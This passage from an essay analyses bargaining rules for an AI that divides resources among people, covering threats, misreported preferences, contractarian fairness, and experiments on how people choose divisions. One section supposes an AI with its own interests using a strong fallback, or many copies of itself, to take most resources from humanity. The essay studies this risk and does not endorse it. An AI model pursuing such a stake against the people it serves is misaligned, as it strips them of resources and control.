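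The idea also applies when people can't pay each other. For Ana and Ben, it gives x = 0.556. At that split, one unit of Ben's utility trades for 1.33 units of Ana's, and their combined utility is worth 1.44 of her units. If Ana moves first, she claims her best outcome, worth 1. If Ben moves first, he claims his best outcome, worth 1.33 of Ana's units, which leaves her 0.11. Ana gets the average of 1 and 0.11, which is 0.556.

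Now suppose Ben threatens to put Ana below 0 by destroying something she treasures. The table shows her share of the resources.

| Ana's utility if Ben carries out his threat | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.556 |
| −1 | 0.333 | 0.464 | 0.556 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.374 | 0.556 |

Under the Nash solution, Ben can get everything by making a severe enough threat. Under ROSE, making the threat worse has no effect, because the disagreement point matters only when it limits how much each person could ask for. Ben can still gain by threatening to destroy a fallback of Ana's that limits what he could ask for. If Ana had 0.4 without an agreement, ROSE would give her 0.733, but Ben could bring her back to 0.556 by threatening to take away the 0.4.

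ROSE also doesn't stop threats that depend on what the other person does, such as a trap that harms Alice unless she does what Bob wants. Such threats still benefit Bob, but in proportion to what he gains if Alice gives in, not to how badly he could hurt her. Diffractor has since reported a rule that provably avoids this problem, though much of the work on it is unfinished.

Protection from threats also has a drawback. Under ROSE, a baker who has already baked a loaf and would otherwise throw it away gets about a cent for it, however hungry the customer is. The commenter who raised this case noted that the baker could agree on a price before buying the ingredients. For an AI, that is another reason to bargain early, before people have put work into things that only others want.

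An AI that calculates an agreement on people's behalf doesn't have to make concessions for every threat that somebody could create. Some people reject the idea of ignoring threats. A driver in a game of chicken could sincerely adopt the policy of never swerving, so it isn't obvious that others should treat that policy as a bluff. Powerful states will also compare any proposed bargain with what they could get by force. But these are reasons to expect threats when people negotiate for themselves, and here the AI works out the agreement for them.

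Forethought warns that even a small risk of people carrying out threats could remove much of the expected value of a future in which groups with different values bargain. If the same resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, which is Yudkowsky's ratio, using 1% of all resources to carry out threats would cancel the good done by the other 99%. People with the best values might be the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. A legal system might prevent this, but Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to one or that it would last.

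### Lies about preferences

An AI that has to ask people what they want must also account for lies. The table shows the share of resources Ben's project gets if he lies and Ana tells the truth. The raw sum adds up the numbers as reported, and the rescaled sum first converts each person's numbers to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ben's report | Raw sum | Rescaled sum | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
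| The truth | 25% | 25% | 33% | 38% |
| Utilities twice as large | 100% | 25% | 33% | 38% |
| Anything below 99% of the resources is useless | 99% | 99% | 50% on average | 50% on average |
| A fallback worth 0.6 | 25% | 25% | 66% | 66% |

Rescaling stops Ben from gaining by exaggerating the scale of his utilities, but he can still gain by lying about the shape of his utility curve. Suppose he says that 99% of the resources would satisfy him fully and that anything less would be worthless. Giving him 99% then yields a rescaled total of 1.01, while giving Ana everything yields 1. The AI therefore gives Ben 99%, and claiming to need 99.9% would have worked too.

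The same lie hurts Ben under the Nash solution. The AI runs a lottery that gives him about a 50% chance of getting 99% of the resources, so his true expected utility is 0.50, less than the 0.577 he gets for telling the truth. He would do better to pretend that he doesn't mind risk, which gets him half of the resources for certain and a utility of 0.707.

As long as getting nothing counts as his disagreement utility, he can't get more than half the resources on average by reporting a false curve. Suppose he already has half and reports a curve that starts at 0 and never gets steeper. Another 1% of all the resources would raise his reported utility by at most 2% and lower Ana's by 2%, so the product of their utilities can't rise. Reporting a curve that does get steeper leads to lotteries, and the same limit applies to his average share.

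A person can get around this limit by lying about their fallback. If Ben claims he would have 0.6 without an agreement, Ana's share under Nash drops from 0.667 to 0.342, just as it would if the claim were true. By claiming still more, he could get nearly everything. People can therefore exploit a bargaining solution by lying about their fallbacks, whereas they would exploit a sum by lying about how satisfied they would be. An AI could use a standard fallback, such as the random dictator, instead of relying on people's claims, but it would still need to know how good that fallback is for each person.

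### An advocate for every person

If lying takes skill, the best liars get the most. Kosoy therefore proposed giving each person an AI advocate that would tell the bargaining system whatever served its client best. Clients would have no reason to lie to their own advocates, and bad negotiators wouldn't lose out to good ones. Kosoy accepted that the result would no longer be the true bargaining solution.

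According to a reply in the same discussion, the advocates would still have a reason to lie to the system. If the disagreement point is everyone's death, an advocate can claim that its client considers some outcomes worse than death, even though the client would prefer them to dying. The AI must then rule those outcomes out, which gets the client a better deal. But if enough advocates do this, no outcome remains that everyone is said to prefer to death. Each advocate weighs the better deal against a small increase in the risk of total failure, and most of the harm from that failure falls on other people.

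Lying about fallbacks can leave both Ana and Ben worse off. Suppose Ana's advocate can tell the truth or claim a fallback of 0.7, and Ben's can tell the truth or claim 0.6. If only Ana's advocate lies, she gets 0.9 and Ben gets 0.316. If only Ben's does, she gets 0.342 and he gets 0.811. If both lie, no split satisfies both claims, so both people get nothing. Each advocate therefore does best by lying if the other is honest, and by telling the truth otherwise. When neither knows what the other will do, in one equilibrium Ana's advocate lies about 42% of the time and Ben's about 41%. The bargain then fails 17% of the time. Ana can expect 0.535 and Ben 0.466, compared with 0.667 and 0.577 if both advocates were honest.

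If failure were less terrible than death, the advocates would fear it less and lie more often. Kosoy agreed that the proposal wasn't very satisfactory and listed some others. The AI could study how people behaved before they had any reason to mislead it, though there may be too little of that evidence. It could start from assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies. Other technology might provide perfect lie detectors, but those may not catch people who have deceived themselves. Economists also know ways to give people an incentive to be honest, but most of them use money, and without money many impossibility theorems apply.

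The most direct solution is to scan people's minds and read their preferences from the scans. That would stop Ben from claiming a fallback he doesn't have or exaggerating his needs, but not from building a real fallback before the scan or training himself to be miserable with anything less than 99% of the resources.

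## Is it fair that the disagreement point decides what the AI owes each person?

Under either bargaining solution, nobody who accepts the starting point can expect to lose. Contractarians think this makes a rule legitimate. They hold that morality consists of the rules self-interested people would agree to because each does better with them than without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* entry explains that everyone's agreement is itself the justification, so the rule doesn't need support from an independent moral truth. That is attractive for an AI whose users disagree about moral truth.

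People whose first choice is for the AI to follow their own values may also have reason to accept such a rule. John thinks the next-best option for anyone who can't impose their own values is a process that responds to everyone's. If everyone tried to impose their own, they would race to build AI and destroy a great deal of value.

However, this agreement is hypothetical, since nobody will ask eight billion people to sign it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement isn't an agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry, contractarians such as David Gauthier reply that the imagined contract is a thought experiment for finding out what rational people already have reason to do, and that it doesn't bind anyone by itself.

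### Gauthier's relative concession

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the most influential modern theory of this kind. Each bargainer starts from the best outcome they could hope for and gives up part of it. Their relative concession is the part they give up, as a fraction of their largest possible gain:

(mᵢ − uᵢ) / (mᵢ − dᵢ)

Gauthier thought rational people would settle on the outcome that minimizes the largest of these concessions. If Ana and Ben start from (0, 0), Ana concedes 25% and Ben 50% under the equal sum, while Ana concedes 33% and Ben 42% under the Nash solution. At x = 0.618 each concedes 38%, and any other split makes one of them concede more.

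That is the Kalai–Smorodinsky split, and Gauthier's rule always agrees with it when there are two people. With three or more, the two rules can differ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* point out. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, equal fractions meant that the AI did nothing, so everyone conceded 100%. Tossing a coin between the projects lowers the largest concession to 50%, so Gauthier's rule favors the coin toss over doing nothing.

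Gauthier also restricted the starting point. Under his proviso, adapted from John Locke, nobody may bring to the bargain what they gained by making others worse off. Suppose Ana's fallback of 0.4 includes a workshop she took from Ben, and without the theft she would have 0.1 and he would have 0.3. Gauthier's rule gives her project 77% of the AI's resources if the bargain starts from what they have now, and 56% if it starts from (0.1, 0.3).

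He justified the proviso by arguing that people who had been robbed or coerced would have little reason to keep the agreement. An AI that can enforce a bargain doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to keep it, so its designers would need a different reason to exclude the workshop from Ana's starting point. The obvious reason is that theft is unfair, but then they would be relying on a standard of fairness that doesn't come from the agreement.

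Even an honest starting point can be so bad that agreement justifies very little. Thomas Hobbes thought life without government would be terrible enough for people to hand all power to a sovereign, and critics note that such an argument can legitimize totalitarian rule. Kosoy's disagreement point raises the same worry because everyone dies in it, and almost any regime that keeps people alive would be better. Most of people's protection then has to come from how the rule divides the gains.

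### Two musicians

In 1955, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to divide evenings between two neighbours. Luke plays the piano, Matthew plays the trumpet, and each can hear the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* entry gives their utilities on scales from 0 to 1.

| Who plays | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Luke alone | 1 | 2/9 |
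| Matthew alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1/9 |

Braithwaite assumed that Luke and Matthew would both play if they failed to agree. That is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew prefers it to silence. Braithwaite's solution gave Matthew 26 of every 43 evenings and Luke 17.

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, traced Matthew's extra evenings to this difference alone and replied: "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness." He then changed the example, making Matthew a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke a violinist who plays sonatas. Without an agreement, Matthew drums every evening and has all he wants. Any bargain that gave Luke a quiet evening for his sonatas would make Matthew worse off, so Matthew may play as often as he likes and Luke never gets one.

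The drummer is a harder case for contractarians than the trumpeter. Luke and Matthew would each rather listen to the other than play through the noise, so an AI could dismiss the noise as a threat that neither wants to carry out. The drummer isn't threatening anyone, so dismissing threats doesn't help the violinist.

Rawls accepted game theory as mathematics and as an account of how rational egoists behave, but he objected to taking people's preferences and positions as given and then calling the result fair. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's later view that a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

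The political philosopher Brian Barry also started from the musicians. His *Theories of Justice* contrasts justice as mutual advantage with justice as impartiality. Il Sole 24 Ore's article *mind the Economy/ Justice 127* applies Barry's argument to delivery riders who accept badly paid work because they would otherwise earn nothing. The rider and the company both gain from the deal, but the rider's gain shows only that the alternative was worse.

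Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, considered couples who gain from living together but disagree about how to share the benefits. A wife with no income may be left much worse off than her husband if they separate. Sen also discussed how beliefs about who contributes what can make an unequal division seem legitimate. An AI that used each spouse's prospects after a separation as their disagreement point would carry the inequality between them into its decisions.

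People's preferences can weaken their position as well. Suppose Ben comes to care about Ana's project too, so his utility becomes √(1 − x) + 0.5x. With the disagreement point still at zero for both, the Nash solution raises Ana's share from 67% to 87%. If Ben is simply generous, he has no complaint. But the philosopher Susan Dimock warns that many cultures train women from childhood to put others first, and that a bargain can exploit this.

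Gauthier's answer was to count only people's preferences about their own lives, much as Kosoy's denosing does. But the philosopher Donald Hubin pointed out that real people may then refuse to keep a bargain based on preferences they don't have.

### A different baseline, or a veil

A contractarian can answer Rawls by correcting the disagreement point. If Luke and Matthew's disagreement point is silence, Luke's share of the 43 evenings rises from 3 to 13 under the Nash solution and from 16 to 19 under Gauthier's rule.

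Luke still gets fewer than half of the evenings, but no longer because of any threat. He gets half of his best possible utility from an evening of listening to Matthew, while Matthew gets only 2/9 of his from an evening of listening to Luke. Luke therefore loses less by giving up an evening, and people who object to threat advantage may not mind if the division takes this into account.

If either man lived alone, he would play every evening, but they can't both have that. Choosing silence as the disagreement point assumes that neither has a right to disturb the other, which is a moral question their agreement was supposed to settle. Some critics think contractarians aren't entitled to such assumptions, such as that the parties start as equals. Others defend these assumptions as part of what it means to bargain rationally.

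The alternative is to have the parties choose a rule without knowing who they are. Rawls asked each person to accept principles in advance, as if designing a practice "in which his enemy were to assign him his place". Binmore (2007) describes Rawls's later version as a lottery over positions in society. Since anyone might end up at the bottom, a rule that abandons people there becomes unattractive to everyone.

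If Luke and Matthew don't know which of them is the pianist, neither has a stronger bargaining position. They also have nothing to bargain about, because both face the same chances and want the same rule. One person could choose the rule alone, as Harsanyi's observer did.

| How to divide the evenings | Luke's evenings out of 43 |
|---|---|
| Nash, starting from noise | 3 |
| Nash, starting from silence | 13 |
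| Gauthier, starting from noise | 16 |
| Gauthier, starting from silence | 19 |
| Veil, with the lower utility as high as possible | 17 |
| Veil, with the average utility as high as possible | 0 |

The last two rows treat 1 on Luke's scale as equal to 1 on Matthew's. A very cautious chooser behind the veil would give Luke 17 evenings, as Braithwaite's solution does, so Braithwaite's division isn't obviously unfair even if the argument for it was. A chooser who maximises the average would let Matthew play every evening, because Luke minds listening less. The veil removes the disagreement point but again requires an exchange rate between the two scales.

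### Need instead of bargaining strength

Utilitarians conclude that the AI should decide by how much each person would benefit, not by how well they could do without a deal. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is sympathetic to this view and would have a machine that serves many people give everyone's preferences equal weight. On this view, if a starving person and a landowner want the same field, the starving person's weak position is no reason to give them less. If anything, it is a reason to give them more, since food does more good for someone who has none.

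However, a utilitarian sum counts benefit, which isn't always the same as need. Suppose two people share some resources and we can compare their well-being. One is healthy and gets a well-being of √y from a share y. The other has an illness that halves the well-being they get from any share, so theirs is 0.5√(1 − y). The sum is largest when the healthy person gets 80% of the resources, for a well-being of 0.89, and the ill person gets 20%, for a well-being of 0.22.

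If the disagreement point is zero for both, either bargaining solution would divide the resources equally, because the factor of 0.5 only changes the scale. The economist John Roemer made a related point about an imagined market in which people buy insurance behind a veil of ignorance. He argued that if a disability lowers what someone gains from extra money, this market would tax disabled people for the benefit of others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* entry reports.

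The utilitarian also has to accept that the AI will make some people worse off, as when the equal sum left Ben with 0.5 instead of his fallback of 0.6. A contractarian would ask why Ben should accept this. The utilitarian can answer that Ben may owe his 0.6 to luck or inheritance, and that guaranteeing everyone at least their present position protects a billionaire's fortune as firmly as a farmer's only field. But that guarantee does protect the farmer, who under a sum would keep the field only as long as nobody else would benefit more from it.

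### Who gets a seat?

So far the list of parties has been fixed, but leaving someone off it matters more than any disagreement utility. Kosoy would admit only people who are alive when the AI is launched. Her first reason is that the AI can identify and track existing people, whereas its own actions partly determine who will exist later. Her second is that a launch needs support only from people who already exist.

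One respondent worried about a minority that wants to keep power. Suppose 90% of people want to bargain again whenever new people arrive, with the newcomers as equal parties, but the other 10% agree only if they keep their own power permanently. If 10% of the remaining power goes to people who refuse to share it in each round, the refusers hold more than half of all power after seven rounds and 99% after 44, even though most people wanted newcomers to have an equal say.

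Kosoy answered that the bargain would not be repeated, because a single bargain at the start decides everything. The 10% would then keep roughly 10% of the power forever. Kosoy found this acceptable because the AI needs their support too, and doubted that any alternative would avoid even bigger problems. The respondent partly conceded, saying that if there were a better arrangement that people could agree to, the first bargain ought to find it.

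This deals with the runaway process but not with the complaint on behalf of future people. Kosoy's point about consent is that future people can't obstruct the launch, which concerns their power rather than what anyone owes them. Barry could object to this point just as he objected to the rider's contract.

Identifying them is a more serious problem, and utilitarians face it too. If the AI adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, a trillion lives worth 0.01 each (10 billion in total) outweigh ten billion lives worth 0.9 each (9 billion in total). If it maximises the average instead, it may prefer a tiny, very happy population.

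### People and animals with nothing to offer

Contractarians usually include someone in the agreement because the others gain from it, since the person can contribute something or at least cause trouble if left out. This reasoning could exclude severely disabled people, many of the world's poorest people, and animals. The philosopher Eva Kittay adds that the bargainers will tend to underestimate the needs of people who look after those left out.

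Lawrence Becker argues that contractarians can include far more disabled people than this suggests. Many already contribute or could do so with some support, so everyone gains from providing that support. For the rest, he proposed insurance that would guarantee decent care to anyone who needs it. But suppose care costs 100 units and a healthy person has a 1% chance of needing it. A premium of 1 covers that risk, while someone who already needs care would have to pay 100. Healthy people would agree to equal premiums only if they didn't know who was healthy, so the argument depends on the veil of ignorance again.

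Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers suggest that people who depend on others contribute by trusting them, because trust makes cooperation easier for everyone. That may well be true, but if this contribution is the basis of a person's claim to care, the claim depends on whether they trust others.

Contribution is much less relevant with a superhuman AI. Ana and Ben added nothing to the resources the AI divided between them. The formulas don't depend on what a person contributed, so a baby or someone in a coma has a factor in the Nash product as soon as the designers put them on the list. But the others don't gain from including them, since each extra person who needs a private share leaves less for everyone else. The designers have to include them because they matter, and this reason doesn't come from the bargain.

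Animals are in an even weaker position. The organisation Animal Ethics notes that Rawls and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon both said their contract theories don't apply to animals. Andrew Cohen has proposed that a contract between people could still create duties to animals. For example, Bob might agree to a contract with Jane only if she recognises duties to his dog, Rosko. If she then hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. The objection is that Rosko is safe only because somebody with bargaining power loves him, while a rat or a farmed chicken may have nobody to bargain for it.

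Kosoy's approach has the same weakness. If a tenth of people would give up something to end factory farming, the AI considers how much they would give up, not how much the chickens suffer. Making every chicken a party to the bargain would instead give chickens most of the bargaining power, because they outnumber people and each would have one factor in the Nash product. The designers would also have to estimate chickens' preferences over lotteries.

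### An AI with interests of its own

We have assumed so far that the AI wants nothing for itself. If it did have interests, a contractarian would have to treat it as a party to the bargain, and it could have a better fallback than anyone else.

Suppose the AI could produce 90 units of resources alone and 100 with people's cooperation. It bargains with humanity as a whole, and both sides value resources in proportion to their amount. If people would have nothing without a deal, both bargaining solutions give the AI 95 units and humanity 5. If each person is a separate party, the Nash solution gives people almost all of the extra 10, but the AI still keeps its 90. If the AI can also run as many copies of itself as there are people, and each copy counts as a party, humanity gets 5 again.

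If the AI could produce the full 100 units alone, people would get nothing. The AI would be in the drummer's position and people in the violinist's.

Gauthier's proviso would help if the AI had gained by taking things from people. Suppose it had taken 30 of its 90 units from them. The starting point then becomes 60 for the AI and 30 for humanity, and they end up with 65 and 35. The proviso would not correct an advantage that came from superior ability alone. The *Contractarianism* entry makes the same criticism of Gauthier's theory as it applies to humans, since unequal talents can bring back domination even after every past wrong has been corrected.

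A utilitarian would ignore the AI's power but would have to count its experiences, if it has any. The AI might then be Nozick's utility monster, a being that gains so much more from resources than anyone else that it has a claim to most of them. If bargaining strength settles what people owe animals, then by the same argument it settles what a stronger AI owes people. People would then depend, as animals do now, on whether somebody with power cared about them.

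### Private utopias

In 2021, Kosoy and Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety and philosophy, argued about whether a fair bargain among people might waste almost everything of value. Kosoy had suggested that a bargain could at least give each person a private utopia, a world the AI would build to their taste. People who wanted to share a world could do so.

Wei Dai replied that for a utilitarian, private utopias are hardly better than extinction. He roughly estimated that they lie about midway between extinction and the best possible universe on a logarithmic scale. If extinction scored 1 and the best universe scored 10²⁰, private utopias would score about 10¹⁰. A utilitarian compares the scores themselves rather than their logarithms, and would therefore count private utopias as about one ten-billionth as good as the best universe.

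Kosoy was not persuaded, because the vast majority of people aren't utilitarians and perhaps nobody honestly is. Kosoy argued that a utilitarian superintelligence would probably kill everyone alive today, since it could use their atoms to make minds that feel more pleasure. Kosoy would still prefer that to an AI that filled the universe with paperclips, but would oppose a utilitarian project if there were a half-decent chance of something better. A utilitarian could avoid the killing by counting only people who already exist, but Kosoy thought this came close to the bargaining proposal anyway. A heavy penalty for death might also work, though Kosoy considered it a patch.

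Wei Dai also found the idea of a utilitarian AI frightening and wasn't defending it. The worry was that someone unsure of their own values might conclude after long reflection that something like utilitarianism is right, but by then the bargain would have divided up the universe. Wei Dai would rather have an AI that first helps people think better about philosophy. Kosoy replied that if most people turned out to be utilitarians, the bargain would produce a universe that suits them. Wei Dai still feared reaching a utilitarian conclusion that most other people don't share.

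Private utopias may be a poor guide to what a bargain would give a utilitarian, though. Suppose 100 people share a trillion units of resources. Ninety-nine of them value each doubling of their resources equally, and each would have one unit without a deal. The last is a utilitarian who values every unit equally and would have nothing without a deal. The Nash solution gives the utilitarian 19% of the total, about 23 times as much as anyone else, because the others care so little about their last few billion units. If only one person in a million were a utilitarian, the utilitarians' combined share would be tiny. Wei Dai's estimate therefore depends heavily on how many people have such values and on whether the others would object to what the utilitarians build.

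Inside the utopias, Kosoy's rules would prevent people from simulating existing people without their consent, but wouldn't stop someone from creating a crowd of low-status people to lord it over. Kosoy agreed that this could be bad, but still preferred it to extinction. The created people would have no say, because they weren't alive at the launch.

### Contractualist AI

Contractualists ask what we could justify to each person, whereas contractarians ask what would serve each person's self-interest. In Scanlon's version of contractualism, someone may reject a principle that burdens them unless every alternative would burden somebody else more. Applying this test to the violinist and the drummer means comparing their burdens. The violinist could reject a rule that never gives him a quiet evening, because the drummer would lose much less by resting now and then.

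Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose an AI that approximates the agreements people would reach under ideal conditions. Their account is close to contractarianism, though they call it contractualism. Everyone must do better under the agreement than they would with their best outside option, and the agreement must be free of deception, manipulation and coercion. The paper suggests measuring the ideal by the Nash product of people's gains over a non-cooperative baseline.

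Calculating the ideal agreement takes a lot of computation, so the AI chooses among methods that take less. It can follow an existing rule, simulate a negotiation, or ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way. It picks the method with the highest expected Nash product after subtracting a penalty for the computation used.

This subtraction makes the AI's decision depend on the scale used for each person's utility, a problem that the Nash solution itself doesn't have. Suppose a simple rule would divide the resources evenly between Ana and Ben, for a product of 0.354, and a simulated negotiation would find the Nash split, for a product of 0.385. If the formula subtracts 0.05 for running the simulation, the AI won't run it. But if we write Ben's utility on a scale twice as large, the improvement doubles from 0.031 to 0.063 and the AI runs the simulation. Someone therefore has to fix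 the units before the AI can decide how much computation to use. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one way to formalise their idea, so a better version might avoid this.

Ruling out coercion also doesn't solve the delivery rider's problem, because nobody coerced the rider, whose best outside option was very bad. If the AI uses that option as the baseline, it will treat a small improvement on it as a real gain for the rider, however much the company gets.

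*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of one AI that maximises some combination of everyone's preferences. The people affected by each system would negotiate its standards without having to agree on a ranking of all possible worlds. A bad standard in one system wouldn't decide everything else.

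Those negotiations would still have a disagreement point. If a hospital and its patients can't agree on how an AI should allocate beds, the hospital might keep its old system while some patients go without treatment. The patients would then have the weaker bargaining position, unless the law gave them a right to care whatever the outcome.

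## Which rule do people choose when they see the results?

The arguments so far start from principles, and anyone who rejects a principle can also reject the rule that follows from it. Some researchers have instead shown people the results each rule would produce and asked which they prefer.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared the sum of utilities with the product. Participants advised an imaginary health department on which of three proposals to choose, each affecting three groups of 33 people. Depending on the scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit, the wait for an appointment or the travel time, or added years of life. In one scenario, two of the proposals reduced the cost of a visit by these amounts.

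| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Even | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Participants had to pick the "best compromise" from three proposals. The uneven proposal had the highest sum, and the even one had the highest product. The third was no better than the even one for any group.

To avoid hand-picking examples, Moore and colleagues generated 19,657 scenarios from the values 1, 51 and 101. The two rules disagreed in 162 of them (0.8%). The experiment used 18 of those 162 and 16 scenarios in which the rules agreed. Of 3,239 people on an online marketplace for small tasks, 646 passed a test on reading charts, and 102 took part in each of four versions of the experiment. One version showed only numbers. Another added a chart on which the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area,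 and a third showed boxes whose volume matched the product. The last showed both charts.

| What participants saw | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 16% |

Participants chose the product over the sum every time, and by the widest margin with the chart meant to favour the sum, so the charts probably didn't push people towards the product. Without charts, many participants may have been guessing. Nearly a third chose an option that neither rule recommended, and when both rules recommended the same option, only 42% chose it, compared with 64% to 76% with charts.

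### Equality or the product?

With only the values 1, 51 and 101, the sum can strictly favor a different proposal from the product in just one situation, the one in the first table. So the main experiment largely tested whether people would give up a larger total for an equal division. A rule that maximizes the lowest gain would also choose the even proposal. So would a rule based on fractions of each group's best possible gain, such as Kalai–Smorodinsky, because the smallest fraction is 50% under the even proposal and 2% under the uneven one. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the plain sum than for the product.

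Moore and colleagues did try to distinguish the product from similar rules. In a second set of scenarios, with values from 1 to 101, participants again favoured the product over the sum. They also favoured it over the rule that raises the lowest gain, where the two differed. When the alternative was a sum with a penalty for inequality, participants favoured the product whenever the two rules gave different answers. For some moderate penalties the answers were always the same, so the data don't show which of those rules people prefer.

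A utilitarian can also accept the even proposal, because the first $50 may help a group more than the next $50. If the benefit to a group is the square root of the dollars it saves, the total benefit is 21.4 under the even proposal and 21.1 under the uneven one. Moore and colleagues note that maximising the product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. They included outcomes other than money, but a person might also value each extra year of life less than the one before.

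Moore and colleagues fixed the disagreement point at zero for every group, so their experiment didn't test that choice. Suppose groups 2 and 3 would each save $50 even without an agreement. The gains under the even proposal would then be 51, 1 and 1, with a product of 51. Under the uneven proposal they would be 1, 51 and 51, with a product of 2,601, so the Nash solution would be the uneven proposal instead. We don't know whether the participants would have switched to it too.

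### What people agree to when their own money is at stake

The participants in that experiment belonged to none of the groups, whereas those in *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints* (Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello, 2021) bargained for themselves. In 15 sessions of ten students each, pairs of one buyer and one seller had two minutes to agree on how much the seller would produce and how many tokens the buyer would pay. If they didn't agree, both got nothing. Their combined gain rose with production up to four units, but a buyer with few tokens couldn't compensate the seller for producing that much. Buyers had 315, 60 or 30 tokens, depending on the session.

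Duffy and colleagues compared the Nash solution with a solution by Kalai, which is the egalitarian solution if both people have equal bargaining power. They left out the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because it responds to a shortage of tokens much as the Nash solution does. The table includes its predictions anyway, since they follow from the paper's formulas for the buyer's benefit and the seller's cost. Each cell gives the buyer's gain in points, then the seller's.

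| Buyer's tokens | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | 51.5, 51.5 | 51.5, 51.5 | 51.5, 51.5 | 51.1, 51.0 |
| 60 | 58.2, 33.3 | 60.0, 32.2 | 41.7, 41.7 | 42.1, 40.7 |
| 30 | 54.4, 19.6 | 56.9, 17.7 | 26.0, 26.0 | 28.1, 25.1 |

The egalitarian solution fits the results far better than Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, and Kalai–Smorodinsky fits slightly worse than Nash. Steinerberger nevertheless cites this experiment as some evidence that people prefer something close to Kalai–Smorodinsky.

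Equality reduced the pairs' combined gains. With 30 tokens, the average pair gained 53 points in total, while the Nash solution would have given them 74. The players don't seem to have wanted equality at first, since both sides opened with offers that favoured themselves and moved towards an equal split as they bargained.

The students could see both people's points on the screen, and a point was worth the same amount of money to each person. This provided the common unit that the egalitarian solution requires. An AI that knows only people's utility functions would lack such a unit.

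Other experiments that Duffy and colleagues review had mixed results. In early experiments, people were more likely to reach the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution than the Nash solution, and in later ones they often split nearly equally. But in one experiment, when an equal division meant a smaller total, a substantial proportion of people chose the unequal division with the largest total.

Disagreement points also matter less in the laboratory than in theory. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) gave bargainers different payoffs for failing to agree. The bargainers responded only about half as much as theory predicts, both to their own payoff and to their opponent's. Suppose two people divide $20, and without a deal one would get $8 and the other nothing. If they value money in proportion to its amount, both bargaining solutions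 give the first person $14. With half the predicted response, that person would get $12.

Experiments by Binmore and others, which Duffy and colleagues also describe, found a different pattern. People split the money evenly unless one of them could do better by leaving, and that person then got just enough to stay. With $20 to divide, someone with a fallback of $8 still gets $10, and someone with a fallback of $12 gets $12. The fallback acts only as a limit on the agreement, which was one of the defences against threats. Bargainers who behave this way gain nothing from improving a fallback unless it rises above half the money.

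### Needs, tastes and beliefs

People given the same numbers may divide things differently depending on what the numbers describe. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. In the first version, Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's body gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. Both men care only about the vitamin.

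In the second version, the same numbers describe tastes. Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and never buys avocados, while Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. In the third, the numbers describe what each man believes about the fruit's vitamin content, and nobody knows the true content. Smith gets all the avocados in every row of the table except the first.

| Jones's grapefruit | Rules that choose this division | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
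|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, and 6 avocados | Equal shares of everything | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 | Both bargaining solutions, if Smith starts with the avocados | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 | Kalai–Smorodinsky from zero; lowest utility as high as possible | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 | Both bargaining solutions, starting from equal shares | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 | Equal sum; Nash from zero | 2% | 35% | 7% |

Each version went to a different group of 122 to 163 people. When the numbers described needs, hardly anyone chose the division that the sum and Nash bargaining from zero both recommend. When the numbers described tastes, that division was the most popular.

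A further question shows that people were equalising vitamins, so the 82% is not strong support for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Yaari and Bar-Hillel lowered the amount of vitamin that Smith gets from each fruit to 20 milligrams. Kalai–Smorodinsky still gives Jones 8 grapefruit, because the change only rescales Smith's utility. But 82% of a new group gave Jones 4, which leaves both men with 400 milligrams, and only 7% gave him 8. Equalising vitamins requires a comparison between people that scale invariance rules out.

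Respondents were willing to compensate Smith only up to a point. When he got only 9.1 milligrams of the vitamin from each grapefruit, an equal split of the vitamin left Jones with just 2 grapefruit, and support for that division fell to 38%. When Smith merely liked the fruit less and would pay only $0.20 a pound, 6% of respondents compensated him and 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit.

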